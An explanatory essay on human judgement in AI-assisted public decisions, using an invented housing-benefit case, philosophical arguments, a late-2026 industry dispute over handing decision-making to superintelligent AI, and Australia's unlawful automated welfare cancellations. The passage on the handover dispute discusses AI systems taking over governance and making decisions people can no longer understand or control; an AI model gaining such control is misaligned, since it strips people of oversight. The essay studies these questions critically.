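# Keeping human judgement and values in public decisions made with AI: what it takes in practice

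## What the aspiration claims and the terms needed to test it

Public bodies in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) when they make decisions about individuals. Judges consult risk scores before they rule on bail, child-protection workers use predictive models to choose which families to investigate, and welfare agencies use software to work out who qualifies for a payment. These are all public decisions, meaning decisions by a public body that change a person's rights, money, liberty or services. The software may be a set of fixed rules written by a programmer, a statistical model fitted to past cases, or a language model that summarises files and drafts letters. In public debate, "AI" loosely covers all three, and several of the best-documented cases involve the simple kinds.

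Governments, companies and campaigners often express the same hope for such systems, that AI should strengthen human wisdom and government should stay rooted in human values. Hardly anyone objects to that statement, which is part of the problem with it. It combines two claims. The first, about judgement, is that officials who work with AI should judge better than they did without it. The second, about ends, is that people, acting through politics and law, should set the aims that government pursues and the limits it respects. A public body can achieve either one without the other.

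In an invented example, a city pays a housing supplement to tenants who earn less than €1,200 a month. Marta, an office cleaner, earns €1,000 every four weeks. She is paid thirteen times a year, which averages about €1,083 a month, so she qualifies. But once a year two of her pay days fall in the same calendar month, and the payroll data show €2,000 for that month.

Suppose the city buys an assistant built on a language model. It shows the pay dates next to the income figure and flags that the jump probably comes from when those dates fell. The caseworker, who used to miss such things under a pile of forms, now catches this one and pays Marta, so judgement has improved by any fair measure. However, the supplier also chose the order in which caseworkers open their files, and because the contract rewards savings, it tuned that order to find overpayments. Tenants whom the city underpays end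 up at the bottom of the queue, where nobody reaches them. The claim about ends therefore fails, because the by-law entitles every tenant to the full amount and no councillor ever voted to put recovering money ahead of that.

Now suppose the council holds hearings, decides that refusing an entitled tenant is a worse mistake than overpaying one, publishes the settings and reviews them every year. A simple rule-based system compares Marta's monthly income with the limit and proposes to refuse her. The caseworker has ninety seconds for the file and sees only the proposed refusal and a button marked "confirm", with no pay dates, so he presses the button. Elected councillors set the goals, but the caseworker used no judgement, and caseworkers' judgement will probably get worse as new staff never learn to read a payslip. The council did not want this result. It had not thought of four-weekly pay,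 and only the caseworker was in a position to notice the problem.

### From Engelbart to the declarations

The claim about judgement has a long history in engineering. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report that Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute wrote for the US Air Force's office of scientific research, proposed a programme to increase people's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to, and solve it. In Engelbart's example, an architect sits at a screen and designs a building for a steep hillside, helped by a computer that Engelbart calls the "clerk". The computer draws the building from any angle the architect requests. It also calculates that one window will cause glare on the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

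Engelbart wanted to improve a trained person together with that person's tools, language and methods, not the computer alone. He counted training as a means of augmentation in its own right. By this standard, an agency that buys software but leaves its procedures, vocabulary and training unchanged has changed one part out of four. His definition also counts faster solutions as well as better ones, but speed and quality soon diverge in an office where managers count closed files. Because the definition covers only capability, it would fit a diplomat who serves a bad government as well as one who serves a good government, so the claim about ends needs another source.

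In *How to Think About Making AI and Social Media Pro-Human*, Reisman (2026) dates his own search for technology that augments people to 1969. He sees that tradition continuing in the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 60 organisations that came together shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Two declarations state this hope in terms that a public body could be held to.

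Delegates of the world's humanist associations adopted Humanists International's *Luxembourg Declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025) on 6 July 2025. Humanists UK, which drafted the text, reported the adoption in *Humanists pass global declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025). Under the declaration's first principle, AI that assists people is welcome, but "[d]ecisions that deeply affect people's lives must always remain in human hands." Its third principle requires democratic accountability for new technologies at every level, from local communities to countries.

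*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed on 4 March 2026, backed by faith groups, labour unions, conservative media voices and progressive campaigners. Hardin (2026) announced the declaration and its backers in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technology. The declaration's signatories want AI tools that "amplify rather than diminish human potential", and they hold that "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems."

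The two declarations differ on whether a parliament may authorise the automated refusal of a benefit that someone needs to stay housed. Humanists International rules this out. The sentence in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would allow it, although the signatories also ask that humans keep the authority and capacity to understand and override the system. A benefits agency would face this difference early, and neither declaration resolves it.

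The claim about ends also has supporters in office. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, quoted Andy Burnham on 30 November 2026 as saying that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public." Burnham was speaking about the danger that the most advanced models might develop without human control. Marta's problem is different, because a prime minister could win the argument about advanced models while a government department still used a scoring tool that no elected person had examined.

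### Practical wisdom, and why prediction is only part of it

Neither declaration explains what good judgement consists in. The classic account is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which calls it phronesis, usually translated as practical wisdom. For an official, it is the ability to see which considerations matter in a particular case and to weigh them well. Aristotle insisted that this takes more than knowing general truths. Someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome will do more for people's health than someone who knows that light meats are wholesome but not which meats are light. He thought young people could be mathematicians but not practically wise, because particulars become familiar through experience, which takes time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* adds that the skills involved are emotional and social as well as deliberative, and that people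 acquire them through practice. Aristotle also distinguished practical wisdom from mere cleverness. A bad man may calculate correctly and achieve his aim, but he has not deliberated well, because what he got is a great evil. The supplier who tuned the city's queue to recover money was clever in this sense.

Modern psychologists have reached a similar account of wisdom in other ways. *Wisdom* (Grossmann, 2024) describes it as sound judgement in complex situations and treats "perspectival metacognition" as central to wise reasoning. This means monitoring and steering one's own thinking, and looking at the matter from several points of view. The Common Wisdom Model, an attempt at a consensus among researchers, combines metacognition with a moral grounding. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) summarises the moral part as balancing one's own interests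 with those of others, pursuing truth and aiming at the common good. The metacognitive part includes attention to context, to long-term as well as short-term effects, and to the limits of one's own knowledge.

Accurate prediction helps with some of this. Aristotle noted that deliberation can go wrong over the general truth (all heavy water is bad) or over the particular fact (this water is heavy), and a good model can correct mistakes of fact that good character would not. But even if a model forecast perfectly which tenants would fall into arrears without the supplement, the caseworker would still have to weigh one family's arrears against another tenant's disability, and both against the duty to treat like cases alike. Johnson and colleagues call such values incommensurable, meaning that they conflict and that no single scale measures them both. A better forecast does not resolve that conflict.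 They also list situations far outside the available data, and processes that change until the old patterns no longer hold. In those situations a model may make wrong predictions with high confidence, and somebody has to notice that the case is unusual.

Johnson and colleagues think that machines could acquire metacognition themselves, and that this would make them more robust and easier to understand. They may be right, but that would not support the claim about judgement. If a wise machine replaced the caseworker, decisions might improve without any official judging better. Whether that would be a problem is a separate question, which depends on the reasons for having human decision-makers.

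Wisdom is also hard to measure. Many studies use questionnaires in which people describe themselves, and Grossmann reports complaints that respondents give flattering answers and that the questions leave out the context on which wise conduct depends. Researchers also disagree about whether wisdom belongs to a person or to a person in a particular setting. So an agency can't test its staff's wisdom before and after it installs a system and publish the gain. It has to look instead at whether officials spotted the fact that mattered, whether they asked for the one that was missing, and whether they were right to depart from the system's output when they did.

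### Rules, discretion and street-level officials

Aristotle divided wisdom about the city into a controlling part, which makes laws, and a part that deals with particular acts and decrees. Modern administration divides its work the same way, and most of its difficulties arise in applying laws to individual people.

Judges, police officers, teachers and social workers are what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, officials who apply public policy to individuals. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, draws on Lipsky to describe the conflict they face. A rule attaches a definite consequence to a definite condition, which makes treatment consistent and predictable. A looser standard leaves room for discretion, the official's legal power to choose between outcomes in light of the individual case. Street-level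 bureaucrats must treat everyone equally under rules fixed in advance and also respond to each person's circumstances. Lipsky called this an "essential paradox" because the more an official does of one, the less she can do of the other. Green cites James Q. Wilson, another student of bureaucracy, for the view that there is no objective way to decide where the balance should lie.

The housing supplement illustrates the paradox. A strict monthly income limit treats all tenants alike but disqualifies Marta. If caseworkers could average income over the year, she would qualify, but one who disliked her accent could use that discretion as an excuse to pick whichever period counted against her.

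When an agency installs an algorithm, the balance between rules and discretion usually shifts towards rules. According to Green, agencies adopt algorithms partly because they want consistency and less individual discretion, and algorithms follow decision rules fixed beforehand, so they cannot adapt on the spot to an unusual case. Much of the discretion moves to whoever chose the settings, who may be a contractor and will probably never meet a claimant. A legislature may well want more rules and less discretion, but the claim about ends requires that somebody with a public mandate made that choice knowingly, and an agency can easily make it by accident in a procurement contract.

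### Where the person stands

How much the software decides varies between systems. In an automated decision, the system fixes the outcome and no person can change it. In decision support, the system gives a score, a recommendation or a draft to an official who decides. The difference matters legally because the European Union's data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", a phrase Green quotes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses a finer division into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. This helps with newer systems that can carry out a task as well as advise on it, since a refusal that has already been sent affects the tenant very differently from a draft.

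In practice, a caseworker who has ninety seconds to click "confirm" on a system's output is formally the decision-maker. But if she has no information to judge the case by and no realistic chance to refuse, the system has determined the outcome.

Designers describe a person's position by reference to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in data and acts on it:

- **In the loop**, a person approves each case. A caseworker reads Marta's file before any refusal goes out.
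- **On the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A supervisor scans the day's four hundred refusals and may stop Marta's, if something about it catches her eye.
- **Over the loop**, a person sets the aims and reviews totals. A council committee sees that refusals rise in certain months and asks why, without ever seeing Marta's name.

Authors use these terms differently, and a single system can have people in all of these positions. Only someone who looks at the individual case can exercise practical wisdom about it, so the claim about judgement depends mostly on people in the loop, and to some extent on those watching it. The claim about ends depends mostly on people over the loop. An agency therefore can't show that it is under democratic control just by pointing to its caseworkers, or that each tenant gets a fair hearing just by pointing to its committee.

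Human oversight is the general term for arrangements by which people monitor, correct or stop a system. It includes human review, in which a person checks an individual output before or after it takes effect, and override, in which that person replaces the output with a different decision. Green uses "human oversight" more narrowly, for human judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular result. He contrasts it with institutional oversight, which concerns whether and how an agency should use the system at all, and wants governments to rely much more on institutional oversight. A committee over the loop may steer a system without ever considering whether the city should have bought it.

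### The questions a public body has to answer

For both claims to be true of its housing supplement, a city would have to answer the questions below in order. Green argues that a system that violates fundamental rights or is poorly suited to the decision should not be used even with a human overseer, so a wrong answer to an early question can make the later safeguards pointless.

1. What does a human decision-maker add in this kind of case, and what do human error and prejudice cost the people affected?
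2. Which decisions may a system make, which may it only inform, and which should it stay out of?
3. Who chooses the system's goal and its threshold, the score above which its output triggers an action, and what say does the public have?
4. What do officials actually do when the system gives them advice?
5. What information, training and working conditions would lead them to judge better with the system than without it?
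6. Does the person who reviews an output have the time, the evidence and the authority to change the outcome?
7. Will Marta find out that a system played a part, receive reasons she can use, and reach someone with the power to reverse the decision?
8. Which identifiable person or body must explain the decision, and what happens to them if it was wrong?
9. How will the city learn, while the system is running, that one of these safeguards has stopped working?

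## Reasons to keep human judgement in public decisions, and reasons against

Philosophers and lawyers have given several reasons why a person rather than a machine should decide whether Marta gets her housing supplement. Others think a good machine would serve her better. Some of the reasons for keeping a person hold only while machines decide worse than people, so they weaken as AI improves. One can identify these reasons by imagining a system that makes fewer mistakes than any caseworker and asking whether each reason still applies.

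### A fact that no rule foresaw

People who want human judgement in algorithmic decisions often assume that officials should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

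1. Justice to an individual requires attention to whatever is relevant in her case, including facts that no rule or earlier case anticipated.
2. An algorithm applies rules fixed in advance or patterns drawn from earlier cases.
3. Therefore only a human decision-maker can do justice to an individual.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells an incident that supports the argument for keeping human judgement, although he goes on to oppose that argument's conclusion. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas could not get federal housing assistance because an automated check that gathered background data from the web had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when "one conscientious human being" looked into the result.

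The second premise is accurate for rule-based and statistical systems, since a model with twelve input fields cannot use a thirteenth fact. A language model that reads the whole file isn't limited to a fixed list of inputs, and in the invented city the assistant caught Marta's pay dates. It did so by generalising from its training data, but an experienced caseworker also generalises from the payslips she has read. So the claim that only people can spot an unforeseen fact gets weaker as models improve. The claim also assumes that people look for such facts, which a caseworker with ninety seconds per file can hardly do.

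However accurate AI models become, a council must still decide whether it should give them discretion. Suppose the assistant reports that Marta is paid every four weeks, but the by-law refers only to "monthly income". Somebody has to decide whether she still qualifies. That takes discretion, which legislatures grant to office-holders. The council could grant it to a machine, but it would then be giving away the power to make exceptions to its own law.

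Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, objects to predictive algorithms in court because law has traditionally drawn its credibility from careful evaluation of the individual, whereas these algorithms draw theirs from patterns in a population. If a risk score correctly predicts that thirty of a hundred defendants will miss their court date, the judge still cannot tell from the score which thirty. Judges also rely on patterns, for instance when they distrust a man because he has missed two earlier dates, but he can tell the judge that he was in hospital both times. Much of what Geddes wants to protect therefore depends on a hearing in which people can correct what the court believes about them.

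### Reasons from someone who can answer for them

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the philosopher John Tasioulas compares cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient wants the most accurate diagnosis and may not care whether it comes from a doctor or a program. A defendant sentenced by a robot judge loses what Tasioulas calls "the ideal of reciprocity among fellow citizens", even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's. He considers this ideal central to the rule of law. He also doubts that a machine could give an explanation that the defendant would recognise as a reason for imprisoning him.

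1. When the state imposes a serious burden on someone, it owes her reasons that she can understand, from somebody who can answer for them.
2. A machine cannot answer for a decision as a human judge can, and it has no share in human solidarity.
3. Therefore a person must make the decision.

Huq's article, which the law professor Cary Coglianese quotes with approval in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, attacks the first premise in several ways. Police officers stop people in the street without giving an explicit justification, and the US Supreme Court turns down most appeals without one. A courtroom may be as opaque as an algorithm to a defendant who does not know the law. A human decision-maker does not guarantee dignity either. In a crowded welfare office, the claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a hurry and may dislike her.

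The point about dignity is good, and some tenants would surely rather fill in a form. The examples of unexplained power are less convincing. A police officer may still have to justify the stop to a court, and perhaps the Supreme Court ought to explain itself more. Coglianese adds that eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers with an automated tool, and that customers who need it return more readily than those who never had a dispute. But unlike an unhappy eBay customer, Marta can't go elsewhere, because she has only one city to apply to.

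The conclusion follows only weakly from the premises, because the person who answers for a decision need not be the person who made it. A finance minister answers to parliament for millions of tax calculations that no official looked at, and few taxpayers feel wronged by that. Sentencing is different because a sentence expresses the community's blame, and it is hard to see how anyone can blame a man on the community's behalf without having considered what he did. The argument therefore supports having a human decide whether the state should condemn someone, imprison them or accuse them of benefit fraud. For a calculation of Marta's entitlement, it supports giving clear reasons and naming a person who is responsible for them.

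The worry that AI cannot give intelligible reasons will probably shrink. Language models can already write reasons that a claimant would understand, although the text may not describe what actually produced the result. But even very high accuracy would not make a machine answerable for its decisions.

### Procedures that citizens can follow

The philosopher John Danaher calls government through algorithms "algocracy". In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he modelled his objection to it on David Estlund's argument against rule by experts, which is that knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to rule.

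1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if the people subject to it can take part in it and follow how it works.
2. The more public bodies rely on algorithms, the less people can take part and the less they can follow.
3. Therefore growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even when the outcomes are good.

Unlike the arguments above, this one gets stronger as machines improve. The more often a system is right, the less reason officials have to question it, and the fewer people will be able to. Danaher considered both resisting and accommodating such systems, and thought neither was likely to succeed without sacrificing other things people value in public decision-making.

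Danaher's second premise is too broad, though. If the city publishes its €1,200 limit, a rule-based system that applies it is easier to follow than a caseworker's hunch. A scoring model whose supplier keeps the formula secret is much harder to follow, even if a caseworker signs off every score. His argument is therefore a better reason to publish the rules and let people contest them than to assign a person to every file.

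Tasioulas adds that taking part in decisions affirms people's status as free and equal members of a community. He also cites a poll in which 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their parliamentarians with AI, which he reads as a sign of disillusionment with democracy. For Danaher, though, the poll raises the awkward question of whether a majority could consent to a procedure it cannot understand. Perhaps it could, as long as it could also change its mind. But voters would then need some way to tell that the system was failing them, so they would still need to understand much of what it did.

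### Judgement as a skill that needs practice

Industrial machinery once made craftsmen's skills unnecessary, and the skills disappeared. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that the same could happen to moral skills, for example among soldiers who work with autonomous weapons or families who leave care to robots. Applied to public officials, her argument looks like this:

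1. Officials acquire practical wisdom, and keep it, by deciding real cases.
2. Automation takes those cases away from them.
3. Public bodies will go on needing the skill, for unusual cases, for appeals and for judging the system itself.
4. Therefore a public body that automates must leave its officials enough real cases to stay competent.

The first premise comes from Aristotle. How quickly the skill fades is an empirical question. The third premise depends partly on how well the AI systems perform. If a system handled unusual cases better than any person, officials would need judgement mainly to set its aims and to notice when it was pursuing the wrong ones. Fewer people would then need the skill, but they would have had less chance to learn it.

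Keeping caseworkers in practice also raises a moral problem, because Marta might get a worse decision for the sake of a caseworker's skills without having agreed to it. Hospitals face the same problem when trainee surgeons operate, and they deal with it through supervision. An agency could ask caseworkers to decide a sample of files before they see the system's output, and then compare the two. The argument for keeping caseworkers in practice requires only this, which would cost far less than having a person decide every case.

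### Inconsistency, prejudice and the case for a good machine

Human officials also have a poor record. Tenants with identical files may get different answers from two caseworkers, or from the same caseworker on different days. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such unwanted variation "noise" and hope that algorithms will reduce it. Discretion also makes it easier for a caseworker to hide prejudice, such as a dislike of a tenant's accent.

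1. People in the same circumstances should receive the same decision.
2. Officials with discretion often decide such cases differently, sometimes out of prejudice.
3. A system gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.
4. Therefore a system treats people more justly than officials do.

The third premise is true of rule-based systems and most statistical models, but less so of language models, which may answer differently when someone rewords the question. A bigger problem is that people with the same input may be in different circumstances. In the month with two pay days, Marta's income looks the same as that of a tenant who earns €2,000 every month, and the rule-based system is consistent in refusing them both. A biased model also harms more people than a prejudiced caseworker does, because it affects every caseworker's files. However, as Coglianese points out in The Regulatory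 Review, an agency can in principle correct a model's bias mathematically, which is not possible with five hundred caseworkers.

Tasioulas replies that some of what looks like noise is not error. In his account, Kahneman and his co-authors treat bail as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, but a judge should also consider how grave the charge is and what detention would do to the accused's dependants. These considerations cannot be measured on a common scale, so two judges may decide differently without either being wrong. Tasioulas thinks this may be a good reason to leave the choice to humans, who express and develop their characters by choosing between acceptable options. That is plausible for someone choosing a career, but a defendant has no reason to care about the judge's self-expression, and Tasioulas accepts that consistency may matter more in public decisions.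 A better reason to leave the choice to humans is that whoever picks one of several lawful outcomes is using the state's power, and should have received that power from the public.

Even so, a wrong decision is no better because a human made it. In 2018, after the community pressed for human decisions, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at identifying defective water pipes. The share of digs that uncovered a defective pipe then fell sharply. Deciding where to dig did not require judging anyone's guilt or merit, and residents needed the defective pipes removed.

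Huq, who reports the Flint case, asks whether there should be a legal right to a human decision. European data protection law contains a version of it, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. He examines four possible grounds: human decisions might be more accurate overall, the person affected might need to take part and hear reasons, machines might neglect the individual case, and automation might have harmful effects on society, especially on who holds power. He finds that none of them justifies a general right. His positive case can be put like this:

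1. What a person can claim from the state is a good decision procedure.
2. Where decisions are numerous and past data plentiful, machines can make fewer errors than officials, and their flaws may be easier to find and repair.
3. None of her other interests generally requires that a human decide.
4. Therefore she should have a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one.

In statistics, a model is calibrated if things happen as often as it predicts. For example, among defendants to whom it gives a 20 per cent chance of missing court, about 20 in 100 miss it. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If one defendant in five misses court, a model that gives every defendant a 20 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish between them. Huq uses the term more broadly, to include respect for due process, privacy and equality.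 He would keep machines out of decisions where there is nothing suitable to predict, and out of ethical or "otherwise morally charged" judgements.

Huq is wary of individual appeals. In an essay for Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved. An invented example shows how such appeals could increase the number of wrong grades. A tool grades 1,000 students and gets 60 grades wrong. Twenty of those 60 students appeal, and reviewers correct 15 of their grades. A hundred students with accurate low grades also appeal, and reviewers wrongly raise 30 of theirs, which brings the number of wrong grades to 75. Huq concludes that review should examine how the whole tool performs as well as single cases.

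His exception for morally charged judgements may rule out much of what he would leave to machines. He considers welfare determinations and the predictive parts of bail and sentencing suitable for them. But if Tasioulas is right about bail, the decision to detain someone falls under the exception, and the machine only supplies the forecast, which makes it decision support. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in the *Fordham Law Review*, add that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted and so change the nature of the decision. An agency that wants to know whether a child is safe at home might end up predicting whether anyone will report the family again within two years. Solove and Matsumi also say that algorithms are not yet ready for the emotional and moral side of decisions about people, and might never be, an objection that does depend on what machines can do.

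A simpler objection on Marta's behalf is that the by-law entitles her to the supplement, and learning that the system is wrong in only two cases out of a hundred doesn't help her pay the rent. She can have a claim to both a sound system and a correct decision. The wealthy parents are a reason to make appeals easier for everyone else and to train the reviewers.

### The dispute of November 2026

The idea behind the Flint case, that it is wrong to refuse a better decision-maker, also appeared in a much larger public debate. On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), which described a view held at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to unnamed sources, many people there believed humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning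 systems far more capable than people. On this view, refusing to give AI control becomes irrational or even unethical once it can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Mills recalled that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He had also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even where humans decide worse.

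Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He compared the question to the old argument about autocracy, saying that quicker decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. A second Axios report, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), gives his principle that no gain in efficiency or security is worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". In Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026), Amodei calls handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but says his view is "mixed" on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish.

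Amodei's rivals said similar things. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had used the same two words earlier that month, when he told a conference that a gradual handover of society's future to AI was a "terrible idea". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. Wang was reacting to an Anthropic employee's announcement of a proof, worked out with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Amodei complained that competitors "repeat slogans" about human control without building anything different. Axios stood by its reporting.

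No chief executive in the dispute defended a handover, but there is some evidence from elsewhere that AI developers accept one. In a lecture covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said the industry had a "silent consensus" because "people share the intuition that it is inevitable," not because they think it good. One AI developer told Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he saw no other option. One executive's impression of his industry and one developer's remark cannot show how common the view is. Critics still doubted the chief executives. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports a handover. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei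 Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that Amodei's reply matches his earlier public statements, but argues that the companies have no workable alternative to a handover.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wants an international "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. One is that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

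Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is also useful for much simpler systems. When a public body delegates a task, someone else sets the aim, can take the task back and answers for the result. When it delegates authority, the system's output settles what ought to happen, and nobody has the standing or the ability to overrule it. Averaging Marta's pay over a year is a task, while deciding whether people with four-weekly pay deserve the supplement is an exercise of authority. A delegated task can turn into delegated authority without any vote. If caseworkers have forgotten how to read a payslip and nobody at the city can explain the queue, the city still has the formal power to take the task back but can't use it. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that autonomous systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". He was referring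 to far more powerful systems, but the same could happen in a housing office with software from 2015.

### What each argument requires

The arguments support different arrangements. The most demanding is a human decision, where a person decides before anything takes effect. With a human appeal, a machine may decide first and a person can change the result. With public reasons, a body gives the affected person reasons they can understand and contest, and takes responsibility for those reasons. Public control of the rules requires only that people with a democratic mandate set the system's rules and can change them.

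| Argument | If machines decide better than people | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen facts (Binns) | Spotting them no longer needs a person, but someone must still have authority to make exceptions | A human appeal to someone who may depart from the rule |
| Answerable reasons (Tasioulas) | Holds | A human decision where the state condemns or imprisons, public reasons elsewhere |
| Conflicting values (Tasioulas) | Holds wherever the law leaves the weighing open | A human decision, unless the legislature has already settled the weights |
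| Procedures citizens can follow (Danaher) | Grows stronger | Public reasons and public control of the rules |
| Skill (Vallor) | Holds in part | Human decisions in a share of cases |
| Consistency | Grows stronger | Public control of the rules |
| A well-calibrated machine (Huq) | Grows stronger | Public control of the rules, with regular tests of the system |

Bail needs a human decision on two of these grounds, since a person can lose their liberty and the law leaves a judge to weigh conflicting considerations. In the ordinary case, a machine could decide Marta's supplement by applying a published rule, provided that she receives reasons and can reach someone with the power to average her income. Choosing which pipes to dig up needs only public control.

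These arguments allow a machine to make the first decision about Marta's supplement, which conflicts with the humanist associations' principle that decisions which deeply affect people's lives must always stay in human hands. Marta could lose her home if she loses the supplement, and many court orders affect people no more deeply than that. But the arguments depend on whether a decision involves blame or an open choice between values, and a small penalty for alleged dishonesty may involve more of both than a large calculation. A city that relies on appeals takes on an extra burden, because an appeal protects only the people who make one. Marta cleans offices at night, and she may well assume that the computer got her income right and not appeal.

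## Deciding which public decisions an AI system may make or inform

The case for human judgement is stronger for some decisions than for others, so an agency can't set one rule on AI for all of "benefits" or "policing". In one housing office, a system might calculate a tenant's supplement, a caseworker might use software to choose which files to reopen, and an official might decide without any system whether a tenant lied on a form. The city should take each of these decisions through five steps before it buys a system.

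1. Write down who decides what about whom, and under which provision. "Modernise the housing supplement" is too vague to assess. "Refuse the supplement to a tenant whose monthly income exceeds €1,200, under article 4 of the by-law" is specific enough.
2. Find out whether the provision leaves the official a choice. If the city "must" refuse above the limit, a system can apply the rule. If it "may" refuse, somebody has to consider whether refusal suits this tenant. Words such as "reasonable" also call for judgement, even in a sentence with "must".
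3. Ask whether anyone can measure the outcome and whether the city can undo a mistake. A caseworker can check an income figure against payslips. Back pay, however, arrives too late for a tenant who has already lost her flat.
4. Compare the system with the present process, and with remedies that need no AI. The cheapest remedy for Marta is probably to amend the by-law so that it averages income over a year.
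5. Choose no system, decision support or automation, separately for each possible outcome. A city could automate approvals and leave every refusal to an official.

The second step can rule out automation even if a system does well on the other steps. The result of that step can also change after the system is running, as it did in Australia when Parliament replaced one word in legislation.

### From "must" to "may" in Australia

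Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments, job-search targets or other "mutual obligations". The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, the agency Services Australia pays and stops the money, and contracted job-service providers record many of the failures. The 2018 software applies coded rules and does not learn from data. Someone who collects five demerits, and whom Services Australia judges capable of meeting the requirements, enters the "Penalty Zone". There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the payment stops and the person loses four weeks' money and has to apply again.

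Until 8 April 2022, an official who found no reasonable excuse had to impose the penalty. An amendment that took effect that day changed "must" to "may". Officials then also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response to the particular person's failure. For example, a job seeker might have missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

Nobody changed the software to let officials decide whether to cancel a payment. An official still took part in every case, but only to decide whether the person had an excuse and to record the failure. The system then cancelled the payment at once. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025) found these cancellations unlawful because officials never considered whether to cancel, and the system gave them no chance to.

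The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), states that the agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, before DEWR's head paused them on 4 July 2024. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, but on average only 16 per cent of people using the employment service over most of the period. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness. A further 45 people wrongly lost payments under a different provision after the pause.

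The error went unnoticed for 17 months, although Services Australia had come close to catching it before the bill reached Parliament. In April 2021 its staff asked DEWR what removing "must" would do, and said it was "critically important" to meet. DEWR replied that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again. DEWR's policy team assumed the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the amendment implied.

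The later quality checks had little chance of finding the mistake, because checks like these can detect when a system departs from its rules but not when the rules are wrong. DEWR tested new software releases against its own business rules, but the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone tested those rules against the statute. Services Australia's checkers did look for decisions that the legislation did not support, but the agency believed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so a cancelled payment looked correct to them.

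Outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter noticed the problem in September 2023. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and went on cancelling payments until July. It did not tell the Ombudsman's office until late November. The Ombudsman accepted that DEWR may not have had to stop in September 2023, but thought DEWR knew enough to act once it had the draft.

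By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received A$872,964 in compensation, or about A$1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged the compensation process neither fair nor reasonable, partly because people had to produce old records to prove what the agencies' error had cost them. The Point (2026) reported that the government has since set aside A$44 million to repair the scheme, most of it for human decision-makers. In August 2026, DEWR's current head, Simon Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations for persistent failures would stay paused until safeguards for human decision-making were in place, probably in early 2027.

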